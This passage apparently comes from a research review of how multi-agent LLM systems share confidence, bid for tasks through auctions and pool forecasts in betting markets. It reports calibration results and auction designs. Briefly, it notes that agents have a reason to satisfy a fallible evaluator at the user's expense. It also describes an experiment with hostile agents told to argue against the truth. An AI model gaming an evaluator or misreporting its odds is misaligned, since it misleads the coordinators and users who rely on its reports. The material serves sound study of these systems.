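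Fan and colleagues train the upstream agent first, then freeze it and train the downstream agent on its reports. They want the downstream agent to learn most from the places where the upstream confidence affects what it does. To find these, they replace the confidence with a note that it is unavailable and recompute the probability of every token that the downstream agent wrote. If Δ is the change in a token's log-probability, the token's weight in the task training is

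1 + 0.5 × (tanh|Δ| − the average of tanh|Δ| over the response).

If seeing the confidence doubled a token's probability, tanh|Δ| is 0.6. If the average is 0.1, that token gets a weight of 1.25, and a token whose probability didn't change gets 0.95.

Fan and colleagues tested three arrangements. In a handoff, the upstream agent answers part of a question that requires several searches, and the downstream agent does the rest. In fusion, two upstream agents answer the same part. In review, the downstream agent checks a complete answer to a logic or mathematics problem. The last two rows of the table come from a test on the finished system, in which they hid the upstream confidence or replaced it with a random number.

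| Accuracy | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Maths review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained on the task | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Several agents, trained without confidence | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| MASCAL | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| MASCAL, confidence hidden | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| MASCAL, random confidence | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

Handing over part of the question without using confidence did worse than using one agent. MASCAL scored 11.5 points higher than that version on average, though the gain ranged from 6 points on MuSiQue, the training dataset, to 20 on 2Wiki.

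The masking test shows that the downstream agent relied on the upstream agent's reported confidence. Hiding it lowered performance on search questions by 6 to 9 points, though some of that drop may be because the agent had never worked without it. The review results are better evidence that false confidence misleads. The mathematics reviewer's performance fell only 1.3 points when the confidence was hidden, but 5.6 points when it was replaced with a random number, so the reviewer could judge the solutions for itself and false confidence made its judgments worse. In normal use, lower upstream confidence led to more searches and more revised answers.

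The benefit depended on calibration. When Fan and colleagues removed the direct penalty on c from the downstream agent's training, accuracy in the fusion arrangement fell to 51.8%, below that of the version that passed on no confidence. Removing the token weights lowered scores by about 4 points on search questions and by less on review.

MASCAL's final answers also had much better confidence.

| Brier score of the final answer | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Maths review |
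|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents, trained without confidence | 0.450 | 0.397 | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| MASCAL | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.149 | 0.082 |
| Always forecasting MASCAL's success rate | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The last row, calculated from the published accuracies, is a useful check. MASCAL beat a constant forecast in every case, but by a wide margin only on mathematics. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.89.

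This confidence can also guide rechecking. Fan and colleagues sent the least confident 20% of handoff answers back for another round of searching, which raised overall accuracy by 0.74 points. Rechecking a random 20% lowered it by 0.17 points. Targeted rechecking still fixed a net of only 3.7 answers per hundred rechecked, so if a right answer is worth $10, each recheck gains about 37 cents and would lose money if it cost $1. Rerunning the same agents is a weak check, presumably because they tend to repeat their mistakes.

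Fan and colleagues also tested the trained agents, without further training, on questions that need longer chains. With three steps, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 32.4% for agents trained without confidence, and with four steps it was 20.2% against 17.2%. MASCAL's Brier score stayed low, at 0.190 and 0.174, while the other agents' rose to 0.521 and 0.674. But on the four-step questions, always forecasting a 20.2% chance of success would score better than MASCAL, at 0.161. MASCAL's confidence still ranked the four-step answers usefully, with an AUROC of 0.76, so a coordinator could use it to choose which answers to check first.

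## Bidding for tasks

An agent bids for a task by naming the payment it wants for completing it. It can lose money if it misjudges its chances, whereas an agent that only reports its confidence loses nothing directly when the report is wrong.

Auctions are useful when agents know something about their fit to a task that the coordinator doesn't. Fradkin and Krishnan take this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people. They argue that auctions are useful even if a coordinator can test all of the few leading models, because a familiar model's success on a particular task is still hard to predict, and because agents with different owners also differ in their tools, instructions and data, which an outside coordinator may never see.

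### When a market beats fixed assignment

Fradkin and Krishnan make the argument precise with a model of two agents, H and L. H has the higher ability on average but also costs more. Agent i succeeds if

aᵢ + εᵢ ≥ d,

where aᵢ is its ability, d is the difficulty of the task, and εᵢ is a random term for how well this particular task suits the agent. Before bidding, each agent learns its own εᵢ and therefore knows for certain whether it will succeed. The coordinator pays only for success, so an agent that can do the task bids its cost and one that can't stays out. The lowest bid wins.

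The table applies the model to agents A (as H) and C (as L) from the running example, assuming their successes are independent. It shows the value of the completed task minus the cost of all attempts.

| Who can do the task | Probability | Market | Always A | Always C | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 | $9.00 | $8.50 | $9.00 | $7.50 |
| Only A | 0.24 | $8.50 | $8.50 | −$1.00 | $7.50 |
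| Only C | 0.14 | $9.00 | −$1.50 | $9.00 | $7.50 |
| Neither | 0.06 | $0 | −$1.50 | −$1.00 | −$2.50 |
| Average | | $8.34 | $6.50 | $6.00 | $6.90 |

The market does at least as well as each alternative in every row, so it does at least as well on average, whatever the probabilities are. This is Fradkin and Krishnan's proposition, and it holds whenever the task is worth more than either agent's cost.

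The proposition doesn't cover trying one agent after the other. If tests detect failures at no cost, trying C first and A only when C fails is worth $7.95, and neither agent has to predict whether it will succeed. Perfect predictions would add only 39 cents.

Real agents are far from knowing exactly what they can do. Suppose A still knows this, but C also bids on a share f of the tasks it can't do. C's bid is lower, so C wins those tasks and fails, and the market's average value drops to 8.34 − 2.34f. That is less than $7.95 when f is above one in six, and less than the value of always using A when f is above about four in five. Fradkin and Krishnan call their model an "intuition pump" and say that agents need only some information that the coordinator lacks. But the gain from that information also has to exceed the loss from errors in the bids.

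### The breakeven bid

An agent that isn't certain of success has to charge enough when it succeeds to cover its failures. Let c be its cost, p its success forecast, b the payment on success and F a penalty that it pays on failure. It expects to break even when

p · b − c − (1 − p) · F = 0, or b = (c + (1 − p) · F) / p.

Without a penalty, this is c / p.

| Agent | Bid from its report | Bid from its true success rate | Bid from its report, $2 penalty |
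|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.88 | $1.88 | $2.38 |
| B | $1.05 | $1.67 | $1.16 |
| C | $1.82 | $1.43 | $3.45 |

B wins with any penalty or none, because it reports a higher chance of success than A and C and a cost no higher than theirs. The penalty mostly affects C, which overestimates how often it will have to pay and nearly doubles its bid.

### Who pays for B's overconfidence

Giving the task to B yields $5.00 on average, whatever the payment rule. The rule decides how the coordinator and B share that amount.

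| Payment on success | Penalty on failure | B's average profit | Coordinator's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own bid, $1.05 | None | −$0.37 | $5.37 |
| Second-lowest bid, $1.82 | None | $0.09 | $4.91 |
| Second-lowest bid, $2.38 | $2.00 | −$0.38 | $5.38 |

When the coordinator pays B its own bid, B loses money because it succeeds less often than it predicted. In practice, an agent in such an auction would bid above its breakeven price, since bidding at that price leaves no expected profit. B could bid up to $1.81 and still win, and it would avoid a loss at any price above $1.67.

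When the winner is paid the second-lowest bid, an agent's own bid affects only whether it wins, so by its own beliefs it does best to bid its breakeven price. But this rule also lets B make a small profit despite its mistake, while the coordinator gets 92 cents less than the $5.83 it would have had if all three agents had bid from their true success rates. B's profit also depends on C's underconfidence. If C had bid $1.43, B would have been paid that amount and lost 14 cents per task.

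With the $2 penalty, B loses money even at the second-lowest price. The coordinator still gets the least reliable agent, but B now pays for more of the damage.

### Why the lowest bid may not be the best

Suppose all three agents know their true success rates. C then has the lowest bid, at $1.43, but A is the most valuable choice, at $6.50 against C's $6.00. The breakeven bid measures cost per success, and it leaves out what the coordinator loses when the task isn't done. (A large enough penalty would bring that in. Above $2.50, A's honest bid is the lowest.)

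Government procurement has the same problem when quality matters as well as price. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed auctions in which firms bid on both and the buyer ranks the bids by a scoring rule announced in advance. For a task of value V, a natural score is the coordinator's expected gain,

score = p · (V − b).

With honest bids, A scores 6.50, C 6.00 and B 5.00, so A wins. *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) showed that scoring auctions do better than several other common ways of buying products that differ in quality, including "beauty contests", in which the buyer doesn't announce how it will weigh the offers.

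A buyer can usually check a firm's promised quality on delivery, but one attempt shows very little about an agent's probability of success. If the coordinator takes p from the agents' reports, B scores 8.50 and wins again. If it takes p from their past results and leaves the bids as they are, A scores 6.50, B 5.37 and C 5.73, so A wins even though two of the three bids are still wrong. The winner of a second-score auction only has to match the runner-up's score, so A would get $2.84 on success and the coordinator would gain $5.73 on average.

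Che found that a buyer's best scoring rule gives quality less weight than the buyer actually does, because this limits the profit that better firms can keep. A coordinator that cares about the total value created, not only its own share, would have no reason to underweight quality.

Fradkin and Krishnan suggest building an agent's quality score from its calibration record, its results on similar tasks and how often an independent checker accepted its work. Zhou and colleagues' system, Agora, already resembles a scoring auction without payments. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) ranks agents by the estimated cost and value of the plans they submit and uses no self-reported odds. The ranking uses a jury that includes each plan's author.

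### MarketBench's simulated auctions

Fradkin and Krishnan computed breakeven bids from the forecasts they had collected on 93 programming tasks, with a $2 penalty for failure. Each auction had one bidder. The simulation drew a secret maximum price between $0 and $1, and the model won if its bid was lower. The maximum price served as the second-lowest bid. The last column shows what the model would have earned if it had known which tasks it could solve.

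| Model | Auctions won | Expected profit per task | Realised profit per task | Full-information profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.6% | $0.353 | $0.303 | $0.391 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | $0.062 | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | $0.077 | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | $0.054 | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | $0.005 | $0.006 | $0.385 |
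| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.007 | $0.227 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks, but Gemini won nearly 16 times as many auctions, mostly because of the penalty. Even if its work cost nothing, a model would have to report a probability of success above two thirds to bid less than $1. GPT-5.2's mean forecast was 63%, so its bids were too high to win most auctions. Gemini's mean forecast was 93%, which gives a bid of about $0.15 before token costs. A bid that low would win about 85% of the time.

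Gemini's realised profit is hard to reconcile with these rules. It succeeded 12 percentage points less often than it forecast, and with each unexpected failure it should lose a payment of about $0.58 and incur the $2 penalty. Its realised profit should therefore be about $0.27 below its expected profit, but the published gap is $0.05. Gemini could have narrowed the gap by bidding high on the tasks it failed, but its poor Brier score makes that unlikely.

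A more accurate average confidence would close little of the gap to full information. A model that solves 80% of tasks and reports 0.80 on every one is perfectly calibrated, and earns $0.10 per task before token costs when it bids $0.50. It would earn $0.40 if it knew which tasks it could solve. This fits the results with the self-knowledge card, which improved calibration but did not raise mean realised profit ($0.082 with the card, $0.085 without).

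### Live routing on 50 tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for real work on 50 of the tasks. Each model stated its price and its chance of success, and the coordinator gave the task to the model with the highest score:

score = p · (utility − price) − (1 − p) · penalty − expected cost.

If the first attempt failed, a different model made the second and final attempt. The penalty for failing was proportional to 0.5 + p, so a more confident model would get a larger penalty. However, the score multiplied the penalty by the model's reported chance of failing. Raising a report from 0.60 to 0.95 increases the penalty by about a third but cuts its effect on the score by more than four fifths. Overconfidence therefore still raises a model's score.

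| Method | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market with six models | 29 |
| Same market, run again | 23 |
| Central router with the same six models | 27 |
| Market with self-knowledge | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |

In the central-router run, GPT-5.2-pro read the tasks and some information about each model, then assigned the work itself. In the self-knowledge run, each model saw its past pass rate before bidding and had to start from that rate minus any past overconfidence.

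The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, and no two rows of the table differ by more. The first market run and GPT-5.2 alone solved 18 of the same tasks. The market also solved 11 that GPT-5.2 didn't, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market didn't, a difference with a p-value of 0.3. So the results can't show that self-knowledge helps, or that a central router is better than bidding.

Fradkin and Krishnan think the market's advantage over GPT-5.2 came mainly from having different models available, since a central router with the same models did about as well. This is plausible, especially because a failed task went to a different model. But the two market runs average 26 tasks, only two more than GPT-5.2 alone, so even the benefit of having different models is uncertain. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the weaker second run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more work and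 did it badly.

The tools made a bigger difference than the routing. With the fuller set of tools, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of these tasks.

### An auction that allows for evaluation errors

In most of these examples, the coordinator can tell whether the agent succeeded. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, designed an auction for cases where its evaluator, the program that accepts or rejects the result, can be wrong. It works as follows:

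1. The coordinator announces the task's value V and commits to an evaluator.
2. Each agent reports a probability p and a cost c, and the coordinator computes the score V · p − c.
3. The agent with the highest score does the task, as long as that score is positive. Let H be the second-highest score, or zero if no other score is positive.
4. If the evaluator accepts the result, the coordinator pays the agent V − H. If it rejects the result, the agent pays the coordinator H.

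If the winner believes that the evaluator will accept its work with probability g, it expects a profit of

V · g − c − H.

H doesn't depend on the agent's own report, so the agent should want to win exactly when V · g − c is above H. It gets that outcome by making V · g − c its score. The best probability to report is therefore its chance of acceptance, which can differ from its chance of being correct. Only the score matters, so A could report 0.85 and a cost of $2.00 instead of 0.80 and $1.50 with the same result. A coordinator that also wants to study the agents' calibration can't assume the reported probabilities are honest.

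In the running example, the scores are 8.50 for B, 6.50 for A and 4.50 for C. B wins and gets $3.50 for a success but owes $6.50 for a failure. It expects to make $2.00 per task. With a perfect evaluator, it actually loses

0.6 × $3.50 − 0.4 × $6.50 − $1.00 = −$1.50,

which is exactly the value lost by not using A. The coordinator gains $6.50 on average, as much as A's attempt would have been worth in total.

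An inaccurate evaluator changes both which agent is chosen and the payment. Suppose it accepts every correct result and 60% of wrong ones, and all three agents know this and report honestly. Their chances of acceptance are 0.92 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.88 for C. C's score of 7.80 beats A's 7.70, and the total value falls from $6.50 to $6.00. The coordinator gains $5.90, because it sometimes pays for wrong work.

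Chen and colleagues prove that each agent does best by reporting honest scores if the other agents' reports contain no information about its own chance of acceptance. That condition can easily fail, as it did when agent D's report showed that A's chance on a hard task was 0.65, not 0.80. If such information can shift an agent's chance by at most δ, a dishonest report can gain the agent at most V · δ, which is $1.50 here.

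The proof that agents never expect to lose by taking part uses their own beliefs, so it doesn't protect an overconfident agent like B. The coordinator is safe from an average loss if its evaluator is no more generous than it should be on average, or if the runner-up's score is usually high enough to cover the evaluator's mistakes. There is also a limit on the value lost through errors,

2 · V · L · (evaluator error + agent error),

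where L is the steepest slope of the curve that turns the underlying scores into probabilities. For the log-odds curve, L is 0.25. B's report is too high by 2.54 in log-odds, so the limit is $12.70, compared with an actual loss of $1.50. The formula shows that losses shrink as predictions improve, but it is too loose to predict their size.

In simulations with five sellers, the sellers that allowed for the evaluator's errors lost less value than those that ignored them. Chen and colleagues then tested the auction on RouterBench, which has recorded answers and costs for 11 language models. A small neural network, rather than the models themselves, forecast each model's success from the text of the question. The auction had higher average quality over a range of costs than five existing routers on all six benchmarks. It led the second-best router by 3.0 points on the programming problems in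 MBPP, 1.7 on school mathematics and at most 0.5 on the other four.

Each bidder also received extra information based on the model's results on the ten most similar training questions. This improved the results by up to 1.9 points, although a central router could have used the same data. No bidder in these tests inflated its report to gain an advantage, so the case for honesty depends on the proof.

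The auction also has practical drawbacks. Every bidder, including the losing ones, sees the user's question. Agents also have a reason to produce work that satisfies the evaluator even if it doesn't satisfy the user.

### Would overconfident bidders go out of business?

Losses can drive out an overconfident agent only if the payment rule makes it lose money. B earns 9 cents per task under the plain second-price rule, so it could continue indefinitely. It loses $1.50 per task under the error-aware auction, but only if the coordinator can collect what B owes. Chen and colleagues suggest that sellers pay money into a reserve beforehand. With $100 in reserve, B would last about 67 tasks on average.

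A deposit wouldn't put B off at the start, because B expects to make $2.00 per task. An agent that knowingly exaggerates would expect to lose money, and a deposit stops it from leaving without paying. Deposits also make it harder for capable agents with little money to take part, and penalties can discourage underconfident agents such as C.

None of this works if the coordinator's owner also pays for the agents' computing, as Fradkin and Krishnan did in their live test. An agent's losses are then only entries in the owner's accounts, and they affect which agent the coordinator chooses only if it uses them as a track record.

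The closest experiment on bankruptcy is *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), in which agents bid for the right to take the next step of a task. The winner pays the agent that took the previous step, and the agent that finishes the task collects the reward. Every agent also pays a regular fee. The system removes agents whose balance falls below zero and adds new ones, either variations on rich agents or corrected versions of bankrupt ones. Each new agent bids slightly more than its current rivals, so it gets at least one trial.

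On a set of financial research questions, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. Without the corrected versions of failed agents, the average fell to 26.0%, and without the variations on successful ones, to 33.5%. These drops show that replacement matters, but not how much of the benefit comes from removing bad agents and how much from adding better ones. Stronger financial pressure didn't help on mathematics problems, where a tenfold increase in the fee lowered mean accuracy from 43.9% to 41.8%. The bids are fixed numbers, so the experiment can't show whether bankruptcy would remove agents that overestimate their chances.

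An overconfident agent could also learn to bid better. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent. The paper cites MarketBench's results as a reason not to ask language models for their odds of success. Instead, each agent has a small neural network that learns from past profits how much a task is worth to it and how far below that value to bid.

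On a set of news questions, this market answered 73.4% correctly. A single agent using the same language model answered 48.4% correctly, and one using a larger model answered 78.8% correctly at ten times the cost. But the market relied on a central model to rate how relevant each agent was to the task, and its success rate was 40.0% with a different learning method for the bids. The market also needs competition. In a simulated translation market with only one agent for each pair of languages, bids fell towards zero, so agents earlier in the chain couldn't cover their costs.

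Theoretical guarantees for such markets assume that bidders have already learned what a task is worth to them. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the highest bidder pays its bid for the right to do a task and collect the reward. In general, the winners create at least 63% of the best possible value on average, and this guarantee rises to 82% if at least two bidders always value the task at half the expected top value or more. But the proof assumes that nobody bids more than the task is worth to them. In the running example, B thinks the task is worth $8.50 to it, but the true figure is $5.00. B could outbid A by offering just over $6.50, and it would then lose about $1.50 per task on average.

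A reputation based on past results can work even if B loses no money and learns nothing. In the scoring auction, the coordinator's record was enough to put A ahead of B. But an agent with a bad record may be able to return under a new name. Requiring a deposit discourages this, as does giving newcomers only a few tasks until they have a record of their own.

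## Betting markets that pool probabilities

Agents can also bet on work that already exists. Suppose one agent has written a patch, and the coordinator opens a market in a share that pays $1 if the patch passes its tests and nothing if it fails. An agent that thinks the patch has an 80% chance of passing should buy the share at any price below $0.80 and sell above that. When trading stops, the coordinator can read the price as the group's probability that the patch will pass. In a task auction, by contrast, the price is what an agent wants to be paid for the work.

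In the examples below, A, B and C again report 0.80, 0.95 and 0.55, but now all three numbers are forecasts about the same patch.

### Hanson's market maker

With only three agents, a trader may find nobody to trade with. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem. His solution is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts its price after every trade. In the most common version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, the program tracks the number of "pass" shares sold, x, and the number of "fail" shares sold, z, and computes

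C(x, z) = b · ln(e^(x/b) + e^(z/b)).

A trader pays the amount by which its purchase raises C. The current price of a pass share is

e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(z/b)),

and the price of a fail share is 1 minus that. The constant b determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

Let b be $10. Before anyone trades, the price is 0.50. To raise it to 0.80, A has to buy 10 × ln(0.80/0.20) = 13.86 pass shares, which cost

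10 × ln(4 + 1) − 10 × ln(1 + 1) = $9.16.

A pays 66 cents a share on average, because the price rises as A buys. If the patch passes, A makes $4.70, and if it fails, A loses the $9.16 it paid. Based on its own belief, A expects to gain $1.93, compared with $1.67 if it stopped buying at a price of 0.70 and $1.48 if it continued to 0.90.

A does best by stopping at its true belief because the market in effect pays it by a proper scoring rule. For a trader that moves the price from m to r, the profit is

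b · ln(r/m) if the patch passes, and b · ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)) if it fails.

The trader's profit is b times the difference between the logarithmic scores of the new price and the old one. The trader can't change the old price, so it maximizes its expected profit by setting the new price to the probability it believes. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes this as a shared scoring rule in which anyone can replace the current forecast if they pay off whoever made it.

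Now let B and C trade after A, each moving the price to its own belief.

| Trader | Price before | Price after | Profit if the patch passes | Profit if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | $4.70 | −$9.16 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | $1.72 | −$13.86 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.55 | −$5.47 | $21.97 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.55 | $0.95 | −$1.05 |

The operator pays the traders' combined profit, which depends only on the opening and closing prices. *LOPMM* (2026) gives the operator's loss as b · ln(closing price / opening price), using the prices of the outcome that occurs. The loss is largest when that outcome closes at a price of 1, which here costs the operator 10 × ln 2 = $6.93. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the maximum loss is b · ln n.

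That is a lot to pay for a forecast about a task worth $10. Setting b to $1 cuts the maximum loss to 69 cents but also cuts A's expected gain to 19 cents, which may not cover the cost of reading the patch.

The final price in the table is just C's belief, because C traded last, so this market hasn't pooled anything. This kind of market maker combines beliefs only if traders learn from the current price or don't have enough money to move it all the way to their own belief. Hanson requires traders to deposit enough to cover their possible losses, so their money limits how far they can move the price. An agent with $2 could raise it from 0.50 only to 0.59.

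### Wealth as weight

Since money limits influence, it matters how agents stake it. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study agents that follow the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. At market price m, an agent with belief p stakes this fraction of its money:

If an agent believes a task will pass with probability p and the market price of a pass is m, the Kelly rule has it bet a fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of its wealth on a pass if p > m, or (m − p) / m on a fail if p < m.

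Their market has no subsidy. The price settles where the bets on both sides balance, which happens at

m = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

where wᵢ is agent i's share of all the money. The price is therefore the wealth-weighted average of the agents' beliefs. If A, B and C start with $100 each, it is (0.80 + 0.95 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.767.

| Agent | Stake | Money if the patch passes | Money if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $14.29 on a pass | $104.35 | $85.71 |
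| B | $78.57 on a pass | $123.91 | $21.43 |
| C | $28.26 on a fail | $71.74 | $192.86 |

A pass multiplies each agent's money by p/m and a fail multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m), where p is the agent's probability of a pass and m is the market price. After a fail, the multipliers are 0.86 for A, 0.21 for B and 1.93 for C. If the agents make the same forecasts for the next patch, its price will be 0.65, because C now holds most of the money.

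These multipliers are the ones in Bayes' rule if we treat an agent's share of the money as the probability that its forecasts are the right ones. After a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the chance the agent gave to a failure and divides it by the chance the whole group gave, and the bets change the agent's share in the same way. Past results therefore set the weights without a separate recalibration step. If 16 of the first 20 patches pass, in line with A's forecast of 0.80, A then holds 89% of the money and the price is 0.79.

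Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes. If L is the market's total logarithmic penalty and Lᵢ is agent i's, then

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ),

with wᵢ the agent's starting share. The proof is short: after all the bets, agent i's share of the money is wᵢ · e^(L − Lᵢ), and no share can exceed 1. With three equal starting shares, the market can fall behind the best agent by at most ln 3 = 1.10 in total, however many patches there are. After the 20 patches, A's penalty is 10.01 and the market's is 10.99.

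### Where wealth misleads

A betting market shifts money towards the better forecasters but doesn't correct their forecasts. The price always lies between the lowest and highest belief, so if patches pass only 40% of the time, the price will fall towards C's 0.55 and stop there. Recalibration would bring it down to 0.40. Since agents are often overconfident at the same time, a coordinator could add a simple program that always bets at the past pass rate. If no agent forecasts better than that, the program will end up with most of the money.

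A good forecaster that is nearly certain can lose almost everything on one unlucky event. Suppose an agent reports 0.99 on patches that pass 99% of the time, and the price is 0.80. One failure leaves it with 5% of its money, and it needs about 14 passes at that price to recover. An agent that reports exactly 1 loses everything after one failure and can't bet again.

Staking only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount reduces this danger. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the agent's own probability and m is the market price. If A, B and C all stake half the Kelly amount, the first price is still 0.767, but B keeps $60.71 after a failure instead of $21.43. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, recent outcomes affected the price more than old ones. This makes the price noisier when agents and tasks stay the same, but it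 could help when they change.

An error that several agents share enters the price more than once. Two extra copies of B with $100 each would raise the first price from 0.767 to 0.84, though they add no information. Averaging can also understate the combined evidence. Three agents that start from even odds and each reach 0.80 from independent evidence produce a price of 0.80, but their combined evidence justifies 0.98.

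Money earned on one kind of task also gives an agent more influence on others. After the first 20 patches, A has about 16 times as much money as C. If the next project's patches pass 55% of the time, as C forecasts, C will need about 17 patches to catch up. Separate accounts for each kind of task avoid this problem, but every new account starts without a record.

Finally, somebody has to settle the bets, and Hanson assumes that people can verify outcomes afterwards with little controversy. If tests are quick and easy, the coordinator should run them instead of using a market. A market is more useful when the answer comes late or takes a lot of work to check, such as whether a patch will cause a fault next month. The coordinator then has to follow up a random sample of the patches it rejected. Otherwise bets on rejected patches never settle, and agents that wrongly drove down those patches'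 prices lose nothing.

### Learning how much to wager

The Kelly rule lets an agent's stake depend entirely on its own belief, which may be overconfident. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, have each agent report a prediction and a separate wager, and use the wagers as weights. The payout is

wager × (own score − baseline − k × wager),

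where the baseline depends only on the other agents' reports and k is a constant. An agent can't affect the baseline, so its best prediction is its true belief. If it expects to beat the baseline by a, its best wager is a/(2k), so agents that expect a larger advantage get more weight.

An agent can still misjudge its advantage over the others. Suppose the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty and the baseline is the average score of the other two agents. Based on their own beliefs, A expects to beat the baseline by 0.043, B by 0.091 and C by 0.111, so the agents that disagree most with the others would wager most. If patches pass 80% of the time, the real advantages are 0.043 for A, 0.009 for B and −0.051 for C. Wagers based on the real advantages would give A 83% of the weight, B 17% and C none.

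Luo and colleagues therefore set each agent's wagers with a small network rather than the agent's stated beliefs. The network reads the model's internal state and learns from past payouts how much to wager. They report that the method predicted about as well as centrally trained ones on four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark. The operator may have to pay out more than it collects, up to a limit it can set.

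### Language models as traders

Few experiments have tested markets made up entirely of language models. *Prediction Arena* (2026) instead gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a public exchange. This test measures how well each model trades, but not how well a group of models pools its beliefs.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether models can learn from a price. Three traders bet through a logarithmic market maker on whether a company would meet its profit target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts. No trader knew all three, but together the traders always knew enough to settle the question. The first round of the experiment had 1,772 markets and used eight models in various teams.

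| Version | What each trader knew | Target met if | Actual facts | Median final price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are yes | All yes | Almost 1 |
| Medium | One fact | All three are yes | Two yes, one no | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are yes | All yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are yes | All yes | 0.50 |

In the easy version, the first trader knows that one fact is a yes and should set the price at 0.75. The second can infer this from the price, combine it with its own yes and raise the price to 1. In the very hard version, which takes much more reasoning, the first two traders should both leave the price at 0.50. The third then has to realise that the second would have raised the price to 1 if the one fact the third can't see were a no.

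Some markets had very large errors that the medians don't show. The mean squared error over all the markets was 0.266, worse than the 0.25 that a constant price of 0.50 would give. In the very hard version, more than 19% of markets ended with a price that put almost all the probability on the wrong answer. More capable teams made fewer of these extreme errors. Public comments, longer trading and advice drawn from earlier markets made no clear difference. In 576 further markets in April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the three easier versions. On the hardest, their markets tended to end near 0.50 instead of near certainty on the wrong answer, which is at least safer for a coordinator that acts on the price.

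*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market much closer to the one in the running example. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question was correct. Each started with $100 and carried its gains and losses from one question to the next over 50 questions. An agent bet only if its confidence was above the price, and it staked a share of its money equal to the difference.

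The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. Two other sets of runs with ten honest agents gave 68.0% and 70.4%, so the market probably does about as well as one agent. Markets of 5 to 40 agents did no better. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. They also nearly always reported a confidence between 0.9 and 1, so their stakes did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

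Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the answers people or other models prefer. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 but also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the trained model would still be the better choice for a coordinator. Mixing different models is a better remedy than skipping this stage, because the correlation between models from different families was 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model.

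They also compared the market with debate when some agents had instructions to work out the truth and oppose it. With one such agent in ten, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. With nine in ten, debate fell to 44.0% and the market only to 59.6%. The market did much better, at about 75%, when the experimenters' program skipped the hostile agents' bets once the right answer's price passed 0.65. Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, although the agents didn't choose to stop betting.

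In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) tested whether bets can reveal a model's confidence. Three models predicted whether six others would answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, they also bet play money on their predictions at even odds, so there was no market price. Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

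| Stake | Bets | Prediction right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Predictions with larger stakes were clearly more accurate, but the payment rule doesn't explain why. At even odds, an agent maximizes its expected balance by staking as much as it can on any prediction it rates more likely right than wrong. The models used graded stakes anyway, so a different model or prompt might not produce them. Predicting well also depended heavily on knowing which models were strong. Four of the six answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86.2% of the time, more often than the predictors were, with or without stakes.

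## Paying agents to report honestly

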